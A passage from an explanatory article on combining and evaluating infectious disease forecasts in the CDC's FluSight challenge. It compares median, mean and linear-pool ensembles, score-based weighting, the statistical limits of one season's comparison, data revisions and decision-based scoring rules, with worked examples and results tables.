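The calibration results were less clear. The plain pools were too wide, as the theory predicts. The beta methods corrected this, but their forecasts in the test seasons were consistently too low, especially at longer horizons and in the last two seasons. The 2017–18 season was unusually severe, and every method predicted too little flu. Calibration was better in the training seasons, so Wattanachit and colleagues suspect some overfitting. They also note that a forecast with overly wide intervals is more likely to capture an extreme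 season. A health department that mainly wants to avoid missing a severe winter might prefer the plain pool despite its worse average score.

### Why the median resists outliers

The FluSight ensemble for hospital admissions takes the median of the submitted models at each of the 23 quantile levels. Suppose five models put the 0.975 quantile for a state at 150, 160, 170, 180 and 2,000 admissions, the last because of a software error. The median is 170 but the mean is 532, so averaging the models would let one faulty file more than triple the upper end of the ensemble's 95% interval.

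One faulty model can distort a linear pool even more. If its whole distribution lies above the others', the four good models account for only 80% of the pool's probability. The upper end of the pool's 95% interval, its 0.975 quantile, is then the faulty model's 0.875 quantile, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.875 = 0.975.

*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes such errors in forecasts for Ohio in February 2021, when a large batch of late-reported deaths appeared in the data as a spike. Some models' forecasts differed by orders of magnitude. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub had already switched from means to medians in July 2020. Over the whole study, the two methods scored similarly in most weeks, but the unweighted mean occasionally failed badly.

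A lone model that happens to be right also has little influence on the median. For example, in July 2021, only one model in the hub predicted rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave. Screening out odd-looking forecasts is also risky because it could remove such a model.

A median ensemble can't widen its intervals much when the models disagree. Ray and colleagues found that the median ensemble's 95% intervals tended to rank near the middle of the models' intervals in width. If most models are overconfident, the ensemble's intervals will probably be too narrow too, although their better centring raises coverage somewhat.

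Howerton and colleagues describe a compromise called trimming, which drops some of the models' probabilities at each point and averages the rest. Dropping the highest and lowest probabilities makes the combined forecast narrower, and dropping the middle ones makes it wider. The median is the extreme case of dropping the highest and lowest, where only the middle probability remains.

### Four ensembles of the same admissions forecasts

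In the first two seasons of hospital admission forecasts, overconfident models faced a target that was hard to predict, so the theory suggests that a linear pool would have helped. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* while demonstrating hubEnsembles, a software package for combining forecasts. They combined forecasts from 42 models by 25 teams, covering 53 weekly forecast dates in 2021–22 and 2022–23, into four equally weighted ensembles: a quantile mean, a quantile median and two linear pools.

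Pooling requires whole distributions, but FluSight teams submit only quantiles. The software therefore fills in a distribution between each model's quantiles, adds tails beyond the outermost ones, and draws 10,000 values from each model. Pools with normal and lognormal tails gave almost identical results, so the table shows only the pool with normal tails, with the baseline and the best single model for comparison.

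| Forecast, 2021–23, without the nation | Average WIS | WIS compared with baseline | Median's error | 50% coverage | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 31.9 | 0.68 | 47.3 | 40% | 85% |
| Linear pool | 34.4 | 0.73 | 52.4 | 57% | 96% |
| Quantile median | 37.7 | 0.80 | 52.1 | 48% | 81% |
| Quantile mean | 39.5 | 0.84 | 54.6 | 46% | 78% |
| FluSight baseline | 47.1 | 1 | 57.2 | 50% | 78% |

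The pool's WIS was 9% better than the quantile median's, even though its medians were slightly less accurate, so the whole gain came from its intervals, which had better coverage in the tails. The quantile mean had the worst WIS, median error and 95% coverage of the four ensembles. For example, after the December 2022 peak in California, its four-week-ahead forecast showed admissions still rising, and more steeply than in the other ensembles.

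The pool scored best in 2022–23, when the peak was early and large and the models were overconfident, but the two quantile methods were more robust in the milder 2021–22 season. Shandross and colleagues therefore expect the pool's wide intervals to hurt performance in calmer seasons.

Later coverage figures also suggest that linear pooling would have had a drawback. Lemaitre and Lessler found that the FluSight ensemble's 50% intervals contained half the outcomes in both 2023–24 and 2024–25, as they should, but its 90% intervals contained too few. A linear pool would probably have improved the 90% intervals but made the 50% intervals too wide.

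### Weighting models by their recent scores

Another way to improve an ensemble is to give more weight to models that have forecast well. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) describes a method that updates the weights of a linear pool every week. The method beat the other combination methods more often than not on one-week-ahead FluSight admission forecasts, scored by the CRPS on the log scale. The test included only teams that had submitted every week.

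Frutos and colleagues tested weighted versions of FluSight's own method over three seasons, including all horizons. They calculated each model's relative WIS over the previous 2, 4 or 6 weeks and turned it into a weight:

wᵢ = exp(−θ × rWISᵢ) / Σ exp(−θ × rWISⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the models and makes the weights add up to 1. The parameter θ controls how strongly the weights favour the better models. For five models, the formula gives:

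| Relative WIS | Weight if θ = 0 | Weight if θ = 2 | Weight if θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20% | 29% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 19% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| 1.1 | 20% | 13% | 1% |

Each week, they chose the θ that would have given the ensemble the best WIS over the same recent weeks. No model could have a weight above 0.3, which would rule out θ = 10 in this example. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub had adopted that limit in January 2022, after Ray and colleagues found that limits of about 0.2 to 0.3 greatly improved weighted forecasts of cases, mainly near the peaks.

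Frutos and colleagues used the weights in both a mean and a median at each quantile. For a weighted median, one lines up the models' values from lowest to highest and adds up the weights until they reach half the total. With three training windows, this made six weighted ensembles, fitted separately for the nation and for the states and territories. The table shows their WIS divided by that of the unweighted median, so values below 1 are improvements:

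| Weighted ensemble | Nation, 2022–23 | Nation, 2023–24 | Nation, 2024–25 | States, 2022–23 | States, 2023–24 | States, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
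| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

In each of the six columns, at least one weighted ensemble beat the unweighted median, but no single ensemble did so in all six. The largest improvement was 20%, for the 2-week mean in the national forecasts of 2024–25. Its 95% intervals covered 96.4% of outcomes, compared with 91.7% for the unweighted median, but its 50% intervals covered 76.2%, even further above the target than the unweighted median's 70.2%. The score improved mainly because the average error of the forecast medians fell by 23%. While admissions were rising in January and February, this ensemble predicted more admissions than the unweighted median did and was closer to the actual numbers.

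The same kind of ensemble did poorly in the national forecasts of 2022–23. The 4-week and 6-week means scored more than three times worse than the unweighted median, and all three means scored worse than the baseline. The 4-week mean had an average WIS of 9,145 admissions, while its medians were off by an average of 5,340. Its intervals therefore made its score 71% worse than if it had submitted the medians alone. A few forecasts with enormous upper quantiles would explain this, and also why the weighted medians, built from the same models, scored close to the unweighted median.

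Weighting was more useful for the states. In all three seasons, the 95% intervals of all six weighted ensembles had coverage closer to 95% than those of the unweighted median. In 2022–23, for example, the 2-week weighted median's intervals covered 87.3% of outcomes, compared with 81.2% for the unweighted median. Both 2-week ensembles had a better WIS than the unweighted median in every season, although by only 2% to 4% in the last two.

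### Why no weighting won every season

Weights based on past scores help only if the models that did well recently keep doing well. In FluSight, the best models changed during the season, and the weights changed a lot with them. A 6-week window gives steadier weights, which suits a season with one smooth wave. In 2024–25, which had several peaks and rapid changes, a short window could shift weight faster to models that were following the latest trend. The weighted median with a 6-week window scored better than the unweighted median in both earlier seasons but worse in 2024–25.

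Ray and colleagues had seen the same difficulty with COVID-19 cases. The model that predicted the Delta wave's growth in July 2021 had the best scores by far, so its weight rose. It then kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. They later calculated the best weights for each week and found little connection from one week to the next. Weighting worked much better for COVID-19 deaths, where a few models were consistently good, partly because reported cases gave early warning of changes in deaths. In November 2021, the hub switched to a weighted median for deaths.

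Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may still be the best choice for FluSight until some weighted method proves consistently better. Nobody knows before a season which of the six weighted ensembles will score best. The unweighted median's WIS was never more than 25% higher than that of the best weighted ensemble, whereas the worst weighted mean's was 259% higher than the unweighted median's. This argument is stronger against weighted means than against weighted medians, which were never more than 11% worse than the unweighted median and were up to 13% better.

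A weighted ensemble also needs several weeks of scores before it can start, so it may not be ready when flu cases start rising quickly. The CDC can't simply reuse the previous winter's weights, because the set of models changes every year.

Frutos and colleagues suggest starting each season with equal weights and adjusting them gradually as evidence accumulates. Ray and colleagues prefer weights that depend on whether the disease is rising or falling, so that the ensemble could favour models that have done well in similar phases. Their approach needs models with a record over several waves.

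## How much can a FluSight comparison prove?

A FluSight season is good evidence of how well a model forecasts, because nobody knows the outcomes when the teams submit. It is much weaker evidence for small differences between models. A season produces thousands of forecasts, but their errors are not independent, because the same few unexpected changes in flu activity affect many of them.

### Live tests and tests with hindsight

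All teams face the same targets, deadlines and scoring rule. They upload their forecasts to a public repository. As Kerr and colleagues explain, it keeps a time-stamped record of each file, so a team can't secretly replace a bad forecast once the figures are out.

The public archive also lets outsiders use the forecasts in new ways. For example, *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) converts FluSight forecasts into the ranges of hospitalisation rates that traders bet on, then scores teams and markets by the same rules. The markets had an advantage in this comparison because their prices update continuously, while FluSight teams submit once a week.

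Most new forecasting methods have only had retrospective tests, in which researchers run a model on past seasons. One danger is that these tests use corrected data that no forecaster had at the time. Suppose a state first reports 100 admissions for a week, later corrects this to 130, and has 140 the week after. A live forecaster who carried the last count forward would miss by 40, while the same method tested on the corrected data would miss by 10.

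*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) describes a retrospective model from Google that appeared to beat the CDC's ensemble at forecasting COVID-19 admissions in 2024–25, but almost all of the gain came from using revised data. The live FluSight challenge, in which a Google model came first in 2025–26, rules out this kind of error.

The other danger is choosing a model's design after seeing which version works best. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Flusion*, give live and retrospective results for the model that won in 2023–24. Flusion averages the quantiles of three models, two of which learned from older flu data as well as from hospital admissions. After the season, the team reran several versions using the data that would have been available each week:

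| Version | Relative WIS, 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| Flusion as submitted live | 0.610 |
| Flusion's final design, rerun for the whole season | 0.622 |
| Main component alone | 0.625 |
| Main component, without corrections to the older data | 0.600 |
| Main component, trained separately for each place | 0.780 |
| Main component, trained on hospital admissions only | 0.857 |

The best version leaves out corrections for changes in testing and reporting. The team had expected these corrections to help, and nobody could have known in October 2023 that they wouldn't. If the team had published only this version, its 0.600 would have looked like a forecast result, though it came partly from choosing the version afterwards.

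The larger gaps in the table are more informative, and the live challenge could not have produced them. Rival teams' models differ in many ways, so you can't tell from a ranking why one won. Ray and colleagues changed one thing at a time, which let them attribute most of Flusion's success to training on several data sources and all locations together. They caution that they tested only one season.

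### How many separate observations are there?

A season with 52 places and 30 weeks has 1,560 outcomes at each horizon. If they were independent, the standard error of a 95% coverage estimate (its typical chance error) would be

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,560) = 0.55 percentage points

But a wave that arrives early surprises forecasters in many states at once. Let ρ be the correlation between two places in the same week, counting each outcome as 1 if it falls inside its interval and 0 if it doesn't. Then n places are worth

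n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent observations. With 52 places and an invented correlation of 0.5, this is 52/26.5 = 1.96. Each week is therefore worth about two independent observations and the season about 59, which raises the standard error to 2.8 percentage points. Other correlations give these results:

| Correlation within a week | Independent observations per week | Per season | Standard error of 95% coverage |
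|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 1,560 | 0.6 points |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 256 | 1.4 points |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 96 | 2.2 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 59 | 2.8 points |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 4.0 points |

Adding places hardly helps. Forecasts for 3,000 counties with a correlation of 0.5 would still be worth only two independent observations a week.

The ensemble's results suggest that a correlation of this order is realistic. At four weeks ahead in 2022–23, its 95% intervals did well in about three-fifths of weeks but covered only about half the places in the rest. A gap that large implies a correlation of roughly 0.3, and variation within each group of weeks would push it higher. (Some of this clustering reflects intervals that were predictably too narrow during rapid growth, not chance.)

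Successive weeks aren't independent either, since a team that misjudges the growth rate one week will often misjudge it the next. If the correlation between neighbouring weeks is 0.5 and halves with each further week, 30 weeks provide only as much information as about ten independent ones. With the correlation of 0.5 between places as well, there are about 20 independent observations, and the standard error is 4.9 points.

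Forecasts at different horizons also overlap, because four successive submissions predict the same week's admissions and the four forecasts in each submission start from the same data. Counting all four horizons raises the number of forecasts to 6,240, but provides much less than four times the information that one horizon does.

Some of FluSight's findings hold even after this adjustment. In 2022–23, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered only 81% of outcomes. That 14-point shortfall is almost three standard errors, even if the season counts as only 20 independent observations. This is a rough guide because clustered misses don't follow a normal distribution, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

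In 2023–24, according to Ray and colleagues, Flusion's 95% intervals covered 96.7% of outcomes and the ensemble's covered 92.6%. Both figures are within 2.8 points of 95%, so one season can't establish that either forecast was miscalibrated at that level.

Comparing two models on the same forecasts is more precise than judging either alone, because a surprise that worsens both scores partly cancels out. But the remaining differences in score still cluster in the same few weeks.

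### Why standard significance tests fit badly

An ordinary significance test that treated all 6,240 forecasts as independent would find trivial differences significant. The Diebold–Mariano test is better suited to forecasts. It takes the difference d between two models' scores in each period and calculates

average d / standard error of the average d

with a standard error that allows for correlation over time. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to monthly WIS values when testing whether geographic data improve disease forecasts for municipalities. Using one combined score per month avoids counting each municipality as separate evidence.

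The same approach would reduce a FluSight season to about 30 weekly differences. The test assumes that these differences vary around a stable average, and it works best with a long series. But in a flu season, they are small for months and very large for a few weeks around the peak.

The same paper estimates uncertainty with a moving-block bootstrap, which builds artificial histories from randomly drawn runs of consecutive months. This preserves the correlation within each run. The paper uses blocks of three months and checks the results with blocks of six and twelve.

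A single flu season is too short for block resampling. A 30-week season contains only five six-week blocks, and the peak might fall in just one of them. In that case, if each artificial season consists of five blocks drawn at random with replacement, about a third of these seasons have no peak, and about a quarter have two or more.

Whole seasons are closer to independent, but FluSight has completed only five seasons of hospital admission forecasts. If two models were equally good, the probability that one of them would win all five seasons is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%. Even a model that won every season would therefore narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

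Rankings add another problem, because a model can come first by luck. If 39 equally good models had season scores that differed only by chance, independently and with a standard deviation of 5%, the winner would, on average, score about 11% better than the typical model. It is much harder to explain by luck why the same model comes first over several seasons.

### Teams and data that keep changing

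Following a model over several seasons is difficult because the entrants change. Twenty-six teams took part in each of the first two seasons of hospital admission forecasts, but according to Mathis and colleagues, only 13 groups submitted eligible forecasts in both.

A model can also change during a season while keeping its name. Flusion's team dropped one component after the first week because its intervals seemed too wide, and added a new one in the eighth week. Flusion's live score therefore measures the team's work over the season, including these adjustments, more than any fixed method.

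Teams choose whether to enter FluSight and which models to submit. In the first two hospital seasons, they could also label a model "other", which kept it out of both the ensemble and the evaluation. The entries are therefore not a random sample of forecasting methods. If mechanistic models score as well as statistical ones, that result describes the models entered, and perhaps the skill of the people running them.

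Data revisions also affect live forecasts. At the start of 2023–24, the latest count was provisional, so the Flusion team combined forecasts made with and without it. In mid-December, Massachusetts's data were incomplete, and the CDC announced that it would not score that week's forecasts for the state.

Ray and colleagues checked whether revisions had affected the result by rescoring only the forecasts whose latest available count later changed by fewer than ten admissions. Flusion still came first. This check probably gives extra weight to small states, where revisions of ten or more are rarer.

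Breaks in hospital reporting are harder to deal with. When reporting of flu admissions became mandatory on 2 February 2022, reported admissions rose because more hospitals were reporting. If hospitals with 80% of a state's flu admissions report one week and all hospitals report the next, reported admissions rise by 25% even if actual admissions haven't changed, and no model of flu transmission could predict that rise.

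Mathis and colleagues avoided the worst of this by starting their evaluation on 21 February. That left 18 weeks of forecasts and excluded the season's first wave, from November to January.

Mandatory reporting paused on 1 May 2024, so Frutos and colleagues left out later outcomes when they scored the 2023–24 season. Reporting later became mandatory again, but the already short record is less reliable for the period of the pause. Submissions also stopped for the week of 25 January 2025, while admissions were rising, so there are no forecasts to score for that part of the rise.

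### Is a better WIS a more useful forecast?

A forecast can score well and still be of little use to health officials. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* points out that repeating recent values can earn a reasonably good WIS, because large changes are rare over short periods. FluSight guards against this by comparing models with a baseline that repeats recent values, but a forecast that beats the baseline still may not improve anyone's decisions.

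Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, distinguish a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches the outcome, from its value for a particular decision. Suppose a hospital must choose how many beds to staff. Each bed costs C, and each patient without a bed causes a loss of L. The hospital minimises its expected total by staffing up to the quantile at level

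τ = 1 − C/L

If lacking a needed bed costs a hospital 20 times as much as staffing one, the hospital should plan for the 0.95 quantile of the forecast. It needs that quantile to be accurate and has no direct use for the median.

The WIS averages the scores of 23 quantiles, which is like averaging the losses of 23 hospitals with different cost ratios. Gerding and colleagues note that the equal weighting doesn't reflect any particular public health decision.

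An error of 50 admissions could be serious in a region with 20 spare beds and harmless in one with 500, but the WIS would be the same in both. In 2023, Marshall and colleagues proposed the weighted contextual interval score, a version of the WIS designed with usefulness in mind. Gerding and colleagues describe its motivation as informal because it doesn't follow mathematically from a specific decision.

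Their own allocation score does. It assumes that an official has K units of something scarce, such as ventilators, to divide among several places before the need is known. The official trusts the forecast and minimises the expected unmet need. The best plan gives each place the same predicted chance of a shortage, so every allocation is the same quantile of that place's forecast, with the level chosen to use up all K units. If place i receives xᵢ and turns out to need yᵢ, then

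allocation score = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, Σ yᵢ − K)

The first term is the total unmet need. The second is the part that nobody could have avoided, because there were too few units. The score is therefore the avoidable shortage, and the best possible score is 0.

One of their examples, scaled up by ten, has two places and 100 ventilators. The forecasts are exponential distributions, which are skewed and fully determined by their means, here 10 and 40. Under these forecasts, the best plan sends 20 ventilators to the first place and 80 to the second, which gives each a 13.5% predicted chance of a shortage. The places turn out to need 10 and 100, so the second is 20 short. Total need was 110, so a shortage of 10 was unavoidable. The allocation score counts only the avoidable shortage, which is the other 10.

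A second forecast, with means of 20 and 80, leads to the same plan and therefore the same allocation score. But its average CRPS is better, at 15.1 compared with 24.5 for the first forecast, because it comes closer to the large need in the second place. The allocation score measures how well a forecast predicts the places' relative needs, whereas the CRPS and the WIS measure how well it predicts the level of need in each place.

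Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of daily COVID-19 admissions two weeks ahead during the Omicron wave, with a hypothetical 15,000 units to divide among the states. These are some of the results for 3 January 2022:

| Model | Average WIS | Avoidable unmet need |
|---|---|---|
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 91 | 995 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 102 | 1,358 |
| CU-select | 133 | 669 |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 159 | 873 |

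JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Following its forecasts would have sent too many resources to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too few to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were too low overall, but they were more accurate about the states' relative needs.

Over 13 weeks, the rankings by WIS and by allocation score were broadly similar. The ensemble had the best allocation score, with an average avoidable shortage of 389 units. Dividing the supply by population, without any forecast, left an average shortage of 464 units, and no individual model did better. A good WIS therefore didn't guarantee that a model would allocate the supply better than this simple rule.

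The exercise was hypothetical. Teams had submitted quantiles without knowing that anyone would use them this way, and the researchers had to fill in the rest of each distribution. The score also doesn't account for fairness between places and applies only to resources that don't change the course of the epidemic, so it would suit ventilators better than vaccines.

FluSight has good reason to keep a general-purpose score like the WIS, because its forecasts serve hospitals, health departments and the public, whose decisions differ and often have no clear numerical loss. A challenge that ranked teams only by allocation score would give them no reason to correct forecasts that were too low everywhere by the same proportion, even though a hospital deciding whether to open another ward needs to know the actual level.

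*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that the ideal forecaster does best in the long run under every proper score, but different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. The CDC could keep the WIS for its main ranking and publish decision-based scores beside it. If it wanted to use the allocation score, it could ask teams to submit allocations directly, as Gerding and colleagues suggest.

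A model can also be useful for what it adds to the ensemble. Suppose model A's errors have a standard deviation of 1. B is equally accurate, but its errors have a correlation of 0.9 with A's. C's errors are 20% larger but uncorrelated with A's. Averaging A's and B's predictions reduces the standard deviation to 0.97, while averaging A's and C's reduces it to 0.78. C therefore improves the combined forecast far more than B does, even though it would rank below B. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) recommends for this reason that reports include how much each model improves on the ensemble and the correlations between models' errors.

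### Forecasting whether flu will rise or fall

Some officials mainly need to know whether flu activity is rising or falling. The international study *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* found that forecasts were most useful when they supported yes-or-no or scenario-based decisions and came with an expert's interpretation.

FluSight added an experimental trend target in 2022–23. Teams divide 100% probability among five categories. Changes at low counts fall into the middle category, "stable", because a rise from two admissions to four may be only noise.

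The categories need thresholds that fit flu's usual behaviour. *A framework for classifying disease trends applied to influenza-associated hospital admissions* derives thresholds for weekly changes in the hospitalisation rate from FluSurv-NET and applies them to the newer admissions data. FluSurv-NET is an older surveillance network of selected hospitals. The 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons had similar numbers of stable weeks, but 2022–23 had more large increases and decreases.

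Trend forecasts can preserve disagreement between models that is lost in the usual ensemble. Suppose a state has 100 admissions. Two models confidently predict 200, two predict 60 and one predicts 105. The median prediction is 105, or little change. If the changes to 200 and 60 count as large, averaging the models' category probabilities instead gives a 40% chance of a large increase, a 40% chance of a large decrease and a 20% chance of stability. Mathis and colleagues raise this possibility because the ensemble has trouble predicting steep rises and falls.

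However, a hospital planning beds still needs the numerical forecast, because a "large increase" could mean a few extra patients per hospital or a full intensive care unit. A small data revision can also move an outcome into a different category, much as it could move ILI into the next bin under the old scoring rules.
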